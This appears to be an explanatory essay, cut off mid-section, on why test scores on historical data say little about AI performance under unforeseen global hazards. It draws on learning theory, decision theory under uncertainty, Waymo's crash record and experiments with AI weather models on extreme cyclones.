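# AI and unforeseen global hazards: the limits of historical data and metrics

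## What is an unforeseen hazard, and how does it differ from an ordinary risk?

An unforeseen hazard is a source of harm that a system's designers did not consider when they built and tested the system. The system can be a sea wall, a bank's lending rules or a machine-learning model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Machine learning is the dominant method of artificial intelligence (AI), and weather forecasters, grid operators and lenders now rely on it. They choose among models largely by comparing scores on past data. An ordinary risk, such as a house fire or a common winter storm, appears repeatedly in those data. An unforeseen hazard is missing from them or appears only in a milder form, so a good score may be little evidence of how well a model will handle it.

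### Training and held-out testing

A small example comes from Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*: use a student's average homework grade to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The data are last year's students, with their grades and results. The model is a threshold grade, and training means searching for the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes about last year. A neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers where this model has one, but the usual aim of training is the same, the lowest average error on the examples. For a model f and n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, that average is

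R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ, the loss, is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The designer chooses it. In another of Seldin's examples, a fire alarm that misses a fire costs its owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. A designer who writes those numbers into the loss will get a suitably jumpy alarm. But the table of losses has two columns, fire and no fire. A gas leak has no column, and no choice of numbers will make the alarm respond to one.

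Low error on the training examples proves little, because a model can store them. Seldin gives the example of a method that assigns each new case the answer of the most similar stored case. It makes no errors on its own training data, since each stored case is most similar to itself. Developers therefore train on one part of their data, use another to choose among candidate models, and keep a third, the test set, for a final measurement. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this splitting the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

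The score on the test set is a metric, a number that people compute from data and use to train, compare or approve a system. It estimates the average error the model would make over an endless supply of new cases, which nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out what must hold for the estimate to be sound. The test data must have played no part in building the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from the same fixed distribution as the new cases. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which the different possible cases occur. When these conditions hold, the score is strong evidence of how the model will perform on new cases. On MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy, so a developer can fairly expect roughly 13 mistakes in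 the next 10,000 digits from the same source.

### Distribution shift

"From the same source" carries most of the weight in that sentence. Held-out testing treats the future as more draws from the distribution that produced the past. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a contract that deployment often breaks. Call the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q. Then, by simple arithmetic,

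error under Q = error under P + (error under Q − error under P).

A test set estimates the first term on the right. The bracketed term is the effect of distribution shift, the difference between the distribution P that a system was trained and tested on and the distribution Q that it encounters in use. More data from P will make the estimate of the first term more precise, but it won't reduce uncertainty about the bracketed term unless someone can defend an assumption about how Q differs from P.

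The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) names two common forms of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a model trained on daytime photographs is given photographs taken at night. In semantic shift, new cases belong to none of the categories the model learned. Shifts can also occur without an outside shock. Seldin mentions a model that predicts network congestion, whose predictions stop being true once operators reroute traffic according to them.

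Out-of-distribution cases are at the far end and would be absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. A finite sample provides no information about them. In the formal terms of *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), the sample assigns zero probability to every region of possible inputs in which it has no example. Training therefore does not penalize anything the model does in such a region. The model may still do something sensible there. For example, the threshold for homework grades will probably serve well for a grade that no student happened to earn last year, but we can expect this only because we know something about grades, not because of the model's test score.

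### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unawareness

Economists encountered the same difficulty long before machine learning. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can give them well-founded probabilities, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from past statistics. One of his examples was a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. Nobody can tell which bottle will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the maker treats the loss as a cost like labour or glass. Fire insurance likewise turns losses into a predictable cost by pooling many building owners.

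A manufacturer deciding whether to build a much larger factory can make an estimate, and can even feel 70 per cent sure of it, but has no set of sufficiently similar factories against which to check that figure. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that cannot be expressed in well-founded probabilities. In Knight's account, it usually arises because the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp, and some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that it exists. Knight also argued that any strong confidence that past proportions will hold in future rests on a prior judgment that the statistics themselves cannot supply, and this applies equally to a test set.

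The manufacturer at least knows what might go wrong. A person can be worse off than that. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. The conservationist lists two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it does not, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These add up to one. Nothing is left for the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself, because that possibility is not on the list. (In the historical case, in the 1920s, the moth did its job. Some other introduced species in Australia did not turn out so well.)

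Steele and Stefánsson define someone as aware of a possibility, in a given decision, if they could factor it in without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Otherwise, the person is unaware of it. The definition is deliberately broad and covers both absent-mindedness and ideas that no one alive has had. It also ties unawareness to particular people at a particular time. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect. The officials who chose hydropower over imported coal gave this no thought, so they were unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice.

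Unawareness and Knightian uncertainty are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) reviews two lines of work. One keeps a complete list of possible states of the world but allows a range of probabilities instead of exact ones. For an untested coin, a person might put the chance of heads between 45 and 55 per cent instead of at exactly 50. The other line of work drops the assumption that the list is complete. Widening the range of probabilities for heads and tails does not help someone who has left a third outcome off the list.

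### The table of knowns and unknowns

Risk managers often sort dangers with the Rumsfeld matrix, a four-way table named after the American defence secretary who made its vocabulary famous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the matrix to AI, classifying risks by awareness and empirical understanding of them.

| | Good evidence exists | Good evidence is lacking |
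|---|---|---|
| **The people concerned have the danger in mind** | Known known: a verified danger that they monitor, such as toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts | Known unknown: a danger they expect but do not yet understand, such as the ways a model may go wrong when it operates other software |
| **They do not have it in mind** | Unknown known: a danger that specialists have documented and practitioners overlook, such as distribution shift in most tests of AI safety | Unknown unknown: a danger that nobody foresaw and for which no data exist |

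Writers fill the cells differently, especially the unknown knowns. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the term for things people know exist but fail to recognise as risks. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses it for implicit knowledge. The second paper also argues that the mathematics of machine learning leaves out unknown unknowns, which it equates with Knightian uncertainty. Knight's own usage is broader, since it includes known unknowns such as the manufacturer's possible failure, on which no one can put sound odds. An unknown unknown, a possibility of which the people concerned are unaware, is the most extreme form of Knightian uncertainty. Knight treated something like it separately, briefly mentioning occurrences so revolutionary that one can hardly blame anybody's judgment for missing them.

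### Three kinds of unforeseen hazard

The table sorts dangers by what people know about them. Sorting hazards into three kinds, by how they relate to the data, is more helpful for judging how useful a score is.

Gray swans are hazards of a known kind but unseen strength. They are physically possible and people can describe them in advance, but they are missing from the record. An influenza that spread as easily as the 1918 strain but killed a much larger share of the people it infected would be a global example. Researchers can sometimes construct a gray swan in detail. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a computer weather model to find small changes in the starting conditions that would steer it towards a chosen outcome. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which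 struck the American East Coast in 2012 after a unique westward turn, but its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's (lower pressure generally means a stronger storm). The record is short and contains no such storm. Hakim and Agrawal found similar solutions for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

Other hazards are new combinations of known ones. The standard example is the American mortgage crisis of 2007, which grew into a global financial crisis. Lenders had long experience of borrowers who failed to repay, but, as Lehman and colleagues recount, they wrongly assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated. Suppose that each of ten loans has a 5 per cent chance of default. If the loans default independently, the chance that all ten default is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. If they always default together, it is one in twenty. The average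 default rate is the same in both cases, so a model could predict that rate perfectly and still misjudge the chance of all ten defaulting by a factor of hundreds of billions.

Finally, there are kinds of hazard that nobody has conceived. Steele and Stefánsson's example is global warming for the early industrialists, since a planet-wide greenhouse effect was beyond the science of their time. They could not have tested for it or insured against it, and they would not have known what to measure.

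The boundaries between these categories are blurred. It can be hard to separate a combination nobody has imagined from a kind of hazard nobody has conceived, and a hazard can change category as knowledge grows. Warming was inconceivable to the first factory owners, conceivable but overlooked in Reykjavik in 1904, and is a known danger today. A hazard can also be unforeseen by some people and familiar to others. Meteorologists can describe a record-breaking hurricane, but it is still an unforeseen hazard for a system whose designers considered only recorded storms.

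### Why global hazards leave so little data

A hazard is global when its harm can reach most of the world through something that people share, such as the atmosphere, the financial system or the air in a crowded room. Pooling losses, which works for champagne and house fires, fails for such a hazard. Insurers can pool buildings because buildings mostly burn one at a time. But there is only one world, so insurers have no set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds, and when all of it suffers at once, no unharmed majority is left to cover the loss.

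The historical record is limited for other reasons too. Past disasters happened under different conditions. The 1918 influenza, for example, spread before there were passenger airlines or effective antiviral drugs. A catastrophe bad enough to end record-keeping would leave no record, so the history available to survivors is bound to look milder than the full range of what could have happened. An absence of disasters is also weak evidence of safety when the record covers a short period. If a catastrophe had a 3 per cent chance of striking in any year, independently of other years, a century without it would still occur about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A hundred years without the catastrophe therefore cannot confidently rule out a 3 per cent annual risk, which most people would find intolerable.

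### AI as a tool and as a source of harm

AI has two roles here. One is as a tool that has to work while a hazard unfolds. Evacuations ahead of a tropical cyclone depend on forecasts of its position and intensity several days in advance. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests AI models on both, because earlier evaluations had raised the worry that such models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. Sharma and Pursiainen have a similar concern about AI in power, water and transport networks. Designers build AI systems for variation they can represent statistically, but a crisis in these networks tends to be a cascade, in which a small fault in the electricity supply or in communications spreads to everything that depends on them.

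AI's other role is as a possible source of the hazard. Yu and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 and the much later GPT-5. The newer model is better by any test of coherence or knowledge, and for that reason it may be able to help design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do. Unlike a forecasting tool, which does harm when its performance drops, such a system can do harm while performing very well on every metric its makers thought to compute. One system can play both roles, as when the software that balances a power grid during a heatwave makes the error that starts a blackout.

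Researchers have to judge the value of a model's past performance separately for each kind of hazard. For a gray swan, they need to know whether the patterns the model learned from ordinary storms or outbreaks still hold for stronger ones. They can partly check this by withholding the strongest cases on record from training and testing the model on them. For an unseen combination, a model may have an excellent record on every component but no record on how the components behave together. Nobody can write a test for a kind of hazard that nobody has conceived, so any reassurance would have to come indirectly, from some reason to believe that a system that coped with earlier surprises will also cope with the next one.

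## What does a high score on past data prove?

Without further assumptions, a test score is evidence only about new cases from the same distribution as the test data. Both the guarantee a score gives about such cases and the limits of that guarantee can be stated exactly in mathematics.

### The guarantee

Suppose a developer finishes a model and then tests it on n cases, which come independently from the distribution the model will meet in use. Each case counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Write R̂ for the measured error and R for the true error. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the two are far apart:

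Pr(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000 that is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A developer who measures an error of 5 per cent can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error lies between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. The margin is 13.6 points with 100 test cases and 0.14 points with a million, so making it ten times narrower requires a hundred times as many cases.

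The inequality holds for any distribution, whether the model is a one-number threshold or a neural network with billions of parameters. It is also cautious, because it allows for the hardest case to measure, a model that is wrong about half the time. For the best digit readers, which make about 13 mistakes in 10,000, a calculation suited to rare errors puts the true error rate between roughly 0.07 and 0.22 per cent. A developer who tests many models and keeps the best needs a wider margin, because it has to hold for all of them. With 1,000 finished candidates and 10,000 test cases, the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points, which is still useful.

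So the method works very well for ordinary risks. But the 95 per cent accounts only for the chance that the 10,000 cases drawn were unusually easy or hard. It does not account for changes in the world.

### When the new cases come from somewhere else

Theorists have tried to extend the guarantee to a second distribution. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter that a company trains on the mail of its current users and then gives to a new user, whose mail is different. With P for the old distribution and Q for the new one, they proved that

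error under Q ≤ error under P + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the two distributions differ in terms of how often models in the class under consideration disagree with each other. Any two models may disagree more often under one distribution than under the other, and half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair in the class. The joint-error term λ is the smallest total error, under P plus under Q, that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, so a model that fits the old one well will do badly on the new one.

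To prove the bound, let h be the trained model and h* the best compromise, the one that achieves λ. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree under Q at a rate at most ½d(P, Q) higher than under P. They can disagree under P only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound. Suppose the filter misclassifies 2 per cent of the current users' mail, half the divergence is 10 points, and a compromise filter would misclassify 1 per cent of the current users' mail and 1 per cent of the new user's. Then the filter will misclassify at most 2 + 10 + 2 = 14 per cent of the new user's mail.

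The company can estimate the divergence without knowing which of the new messages are spam. Roughly, it trains a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, and the better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But this requires some new messages, and before a pandemic or a record-breaking storm there is no sample from Q. A simulator can produce substitutes, as Hakim and Agrawal's did for Atlantic hurricanes, but the estimate then applies to the simulated distribution, and someone has to argue that the real one will resemble it.

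Even after the new conditions arrive, λ remains unknown until the correct answers are available, because computing it requires those as well as the cases. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021), a paper on methods for adapting models to new data, notes that most such methods ignore λ, and that the bound can be uninformative even when λ is zero. Ben-David and colleagues' full statement also adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, which grows as the sample shrinks. With 10,000 messages from each side and a fairly simple class of models (a VC dimension of 10, in the standard measure of flexibility), I calculate an allowance of about 57 percentage points.

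The bound may give no protection against a hazard unlike anything in the data. If the class contains two models that agree on every old case and disagree on every new one, half the divergence is 100 percentage points, and the bound shows only that the error will be no more than 100 per cent.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem even more damaging. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with a bowl of oatmeal. Every morning someone guesses whether today's bowl will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. The rule "always guess tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and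 three mistakes in the last. Every other rule has the same tally, including the rule of always predicting the opposite of what happened yesterday. Averaged over the eight histories, each rule is wrong half the time.

Suppose a bowl of food can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and a learner has tasted six. The two unseen bowls could each taste good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both bowls in one outcome, about one bowl in two outcomes, and about neither in the fourth. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On that reading, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score has no better justification than one who picks the model with the worst.

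This conclusion goes too far. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, the averages give every possible history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that each morning's bowl is a fair coin toss, unrelated to any other. That assumption already rules out learning. There is also good evidence that it is false. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) compares real datasets with the patternless data of Wolpert's theorem. Almost nothing can compress the patternless data, but real datasets compress very well, so they contain regularities that a learner can use.

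No procedure that uses only data succeeds in every situation, so every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favor some patterns over others. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that an algorithm can therefore be justified relative to a chosen set of models, but that the choice itself has no absolute justification. A model's record on ordinary storms is evidence of how it will perform on extraordinary ones if there is reason, from outside the test score, to think that its inductive bias fits the physics of both.

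### What an average hides

So far the trouble has come from cases that the test data lack. A hazard can also be present in the data and still have almost no effect on the score. If hazard cases make up a share p of the data, then

overall error = (1 − p) × error on ordinary cases + p × error on hazard cases.

If p is 0.1 per cent, a model that fails every hazard case scores only 0.1 percentage points lower than one that handles them all. A penalty this small can mislead a developer. Suppose model A misjudges 2 per cent of ordinary cases and never fails on the hazard, while model B misjudges 1.8 per cent of ordinary cases and always fails on the hazard. Their overall errors are about 2.0 and 1.9 per cent, so B scores better. A test set of 10,000 would contain only about ten hazard cases, and their effect on the score would be far smaller than Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points.

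A developer who knows about the hazard can fix this by scoring it separately or by penalising those mistakes more heavily. Separate scoring needs enough cases, and statisticians estimate how many with the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

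For the ten hazard cases in that test set, a perfect result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent (the approximation gives 30, but it is rough for such a small sample). Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 hazard cases without a failure, and a developer sampling at random would need 300,000 cases to find them. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

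### Waymo's record

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities and has one of the largest safety records of any AI system outside a laboratory. Waymo reported that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. That works out to roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reported 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 per cent, which works out to about three instead of 58. A count of three could easily have been one or eight by chance. Allowing for that, and treating the human figure as exact, the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent.

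These are the company's own comparisons, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts it at 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco.

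Then, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another moved to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The construction incident, which the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November, caused no collisions or injuries, but the department cited "recurring incursions" of the same kind. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving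 cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The record and the ban are compatible. A car that enters a closure and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash. Even if such mistakes did cause injuries, the average would barely change. Suppose a car passes an active freeway closure once every 100,000 miles, or 2,700 times in 270 million miles. If the cars mishandled every closure and one mistake in a hundred injured somebody, there would be 27 more injury crashes, and the reduction would be 79 per cent instead of 82. An earlier edition of Waymo's data compared its cars with human crash rates on surface streets. If the 2026 comparison still uses surface streets, it doesn't show how the cars compare with humans on freeways.

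By the rule of three, a kind of accident that had never occurred in 270 million miles would have a rate below about one in 90 million miles. The rule gives a much weaker limit for the supposed 2,700 closures. If none of those encounters had ended in a crash, the chance of a crash per encounter could still be as high as one in 900. The rule also assumes independent trials, but all the cars run the same company's software, and three of them drove into the same closure. When a human driver misreads a line of cones, other drivers usually don't make the same mistake, but a flaw in shared software can appear in every car that reaches the same spot. The 270 million miles of robotaxi driving may therefore contain fewer independent trials than the distance suggests.

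The record is still useful for judging how the cars handle surprises. Over that distance, they must have met thousands of situations that no engineer had listed, and they still had far fewer injury crashes than people do. But the record is much stronger evidence about surprises that happen to one car at a time, every few million miles across the fleet, than about an event such as a major earthquake, which affects every car in a city at once and may not be in the record.

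### Underspecification

Two models with the same score may have learned different things. Underspecification means that many models fit the data equally well but behave differently under new conditions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives an example. In photographs, birds tend to appear in nature and cars in cities. If they always do in the training data, and the model can use two features, the shape of the object and the background, then four rules fit the data perfectly: go by shape, go by background, answer "bird" only if both features suggest a bird, or answer "bird" if either does.

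| Photograph | Shape | Background | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in a wood (in the data) | bird | bird | bird | bird |
| Car in a street (in the data) | car | car | car | car |
| Bird in a street (not in the data) | bird | car | car | bird |
| Car in a wood (not in the data) | car | bird | car | bird |

All four score 100 per cent on any test set from the same source. Between them, they give all four possible combinations of answers for the two unseen photographs, just as there were four possible combinations for the two untasted bowls of oatmeal.

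In a small model, we can work out exactly which rule training produces. Let s be +1 for a bird's shape and −1 for a car's, and let b be +1 for a wood and −1 for a street. The model computes w₁s + w₂b and answers "bird" when the result is positive. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the squared error. Because s and b are always equal in the training data, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, and the difference between them stays the same throughout. Starting weights of 0.1 and −0.1 therefore end up as 0.6 and 0.4. For a bird in a street, the model then computes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and answers correctly. If the starting weights are −0.1 and 0.1, it computes −0.2 and answers "car". The random starting weights determine which answer it gives, and the training data has no influence on it.

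D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this also happened in the full-sized systems of the time. The team, mostly from Google, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test set they performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger image collection, was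 more accurate throughout but had the same problem, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

The medical results were similar. The team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the models on these images than on the standard test. In genetics, the team built 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye, using data mostly from British people. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British people. Their performance varied far more on people outside that group, and the correlation between their rankings on the two tests was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

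D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example was an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that rate. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. Without intervention, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at the same time, and the second with about 4.5 per cent. They found other pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. They also noted that epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

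They distinguished these failures from an older and better-known kind, in which the training data make the wrong feature useful for prediction. For example, a skin-cancer classifier had come to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, every well-trained copy should share the defect. With underspecification, the copies fail differently, and some may not fail at all. A sound model may therefore be among those that training can produce, and choosing it need not lower the score. But someone has to identify it by testing the models under the new conditions, which requires anticipating those conditions.

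### Accuracy on the line

A better score on past data often helps a great deal in choosing a model for changed conditions, which would not happen if underspecification were the only factor. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on test sets from before and after a distribution shift. It plotted each model's accuracy after the shift against its accuracy before, on axes stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, and the models fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between models on satellite photographs taken in later years, with accuracy measured in the worst-performing region of the world, and for more than 99 per cent on a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set.

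The models lost accuracy after the shift, often a lot. But the models that were more accurate before the shift were nearly always more accurate after it, and extra training data or longer training raised both accuracies along the same line. This pattern is far more regular than the bounds from learning theory would suggest, since those only limit how much the two accuracies can differ.

The finding can be reconciled with the result from the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because Miller and colleagues compared models that differed widely in accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were nearly tied. Height and weight are strongly correlated in general, but among people whose heights differ by a millimetre, height is useless for predicting who is heavier. Similarly, a jump from 70 to 90 per cent on the old data usually predicts better performance on the new data, but a lead of a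 tenth of a point is very weak evidence of it.

*Accuracy on the Line* also reports exceptions, the clearest of which involved slides of breast tissue. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on slides from the hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Researchers also need correct answers from the new conditions before they can find the line's slope, or tell whether there is a line at all.

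Later work has made the exceptions look more important. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers, for instance from the model's confidence or from how often different models agree. Across 1,444 models and 29 datasets, most of the methods did well when the shift consisted of artificial damage such as blurring, but generally failed when it was natural. The study did not directly test Miller's line, but it counts against the hope of predicting performance after a shift before anyone has checked the answers.

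*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct counterexample. The researchers studied text from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites, where the thing to be detected is more common in one source. A model can then do well partly by recognizing the source from its abbreviations and style. In the training data, the rate was about four times as high in one source as in the other, and the researchers reversed this ratio to test models under new conditions. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of cases a model handles worst. With ordinary training, it was 83 per cent after the reversal for mentions of drug abuse, 51 per cent for hate speech and 37 per cent for deaths in hospital, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

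Across five training runs with different seeds, accuracy before the shift did not reliably predict accuracy after it. Five runs of one method cover a narrow range of scores, so that alone would not contradict a line fitted to thousands of varied models. The training curves are harder to reconcile with such a line, because accuracy before the shift was high from early in training, while accuracy after it rose slowly or, in some cases, fell. The size of the shift did predict the result, accounting for 86 to 97 per cent of the variation in the three datasets. This helps a hospital that knows which proportion is going to change.

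### Goodhart's law

Those falling curves are an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Often the only damage is a false impression of progress. If 1,000 models all have a true error of 5 per cent, the best result on a test set of 10,000 cases will be an error of about 4.3 per cent, purely by chance. A developer who picks that model gets one that is no better or worse than the others, but will overestimate how good it is.

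It is worse when pushing up the score pushes down performance elsewhere. Let M be the metric and V the performance under new conditions, both of which depend on the model's adjustable numbers. Training moves those numbers a small step η in the direction that raises M fastest, which mathematicians write as ∇M. The effect on V is then approximately

change in V ≈ η (∇M · ∇V).

The product in brackets is positive if the changes that improve the score also tend to improve performance under the new conditions. If this were usually true, we would see accuracy on the line. If the product is zero, V does not change. If it is negative, every step that improves the score makes the model worse under the new conditions. A developer cannot find the sign from past data alone, because V depends on cases that those data do not contain.

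The product can turn negative when a useful feature changes its meaning. In the bird example, a rule based on shape might be right 90 per cent of the time in the training data, and one based on background 95 per cent of the time. A developer choosing by score will pick the background rule. If backgrounds later become misleading, that rule might be right only 5 per cent of the time, while the shape rule would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

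Optimization can also remove spare capacity that has not been needed before. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, has never needed more than 80, and reports its cost per patient. Closing 20 beds lowers that cost every year and would not have caused a shortage in any past year. If an epidemic then brings in 100 patients at once, the hospital has to turn away 20 people it could have treated before the closures.

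## Can AI weather models forecast extremes beyond anything on record?

Researchers have measured how data-driven models behave beyond the range of their training data more thoroughly in weather forecasting than in any other field. Forecasters can check every prediction within days, places all over the world keep breaking records, and AI models can be compared with physics-based ones. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it, using the same equations whether or not conditions exceed the historical record.

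An AI weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. It makes longer forecasts by repeating that step. Most such models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2 per cent of 1,320. But these scores are averages over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so they mostly reflect how well the models predict ordinary weather.

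### Training a model without strong storms

The cleanest test is to remove the extremes from the training data and see whether the model can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from the chip company Nvidia. They trained 25 copies, using five training sets and five random starting points for each. One set contained all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. To control for the smaller amount of data, a third set dropped a random quarter but kept every strong storm. The last two left out strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic.

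Sun and colleagues then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The copies trained on all the data, and those trained on all but a random quarter of it, forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though their forecast storms were somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong storms failed to forecast the intensification. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they all forecast that the storm would weaken at first, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hectopascals. Nearly all the forecasts from the other two groups fell below 970. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm that was already strong, the copies trained without strong storms weakened it towards the range in their training data. In a few runs the pressure reached 970, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

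None of this was visible in the usual scores. The copies trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones, and even the paths of strong cyclones. This resembles underspecification, except that here the models differed because of their training data rather than chance.

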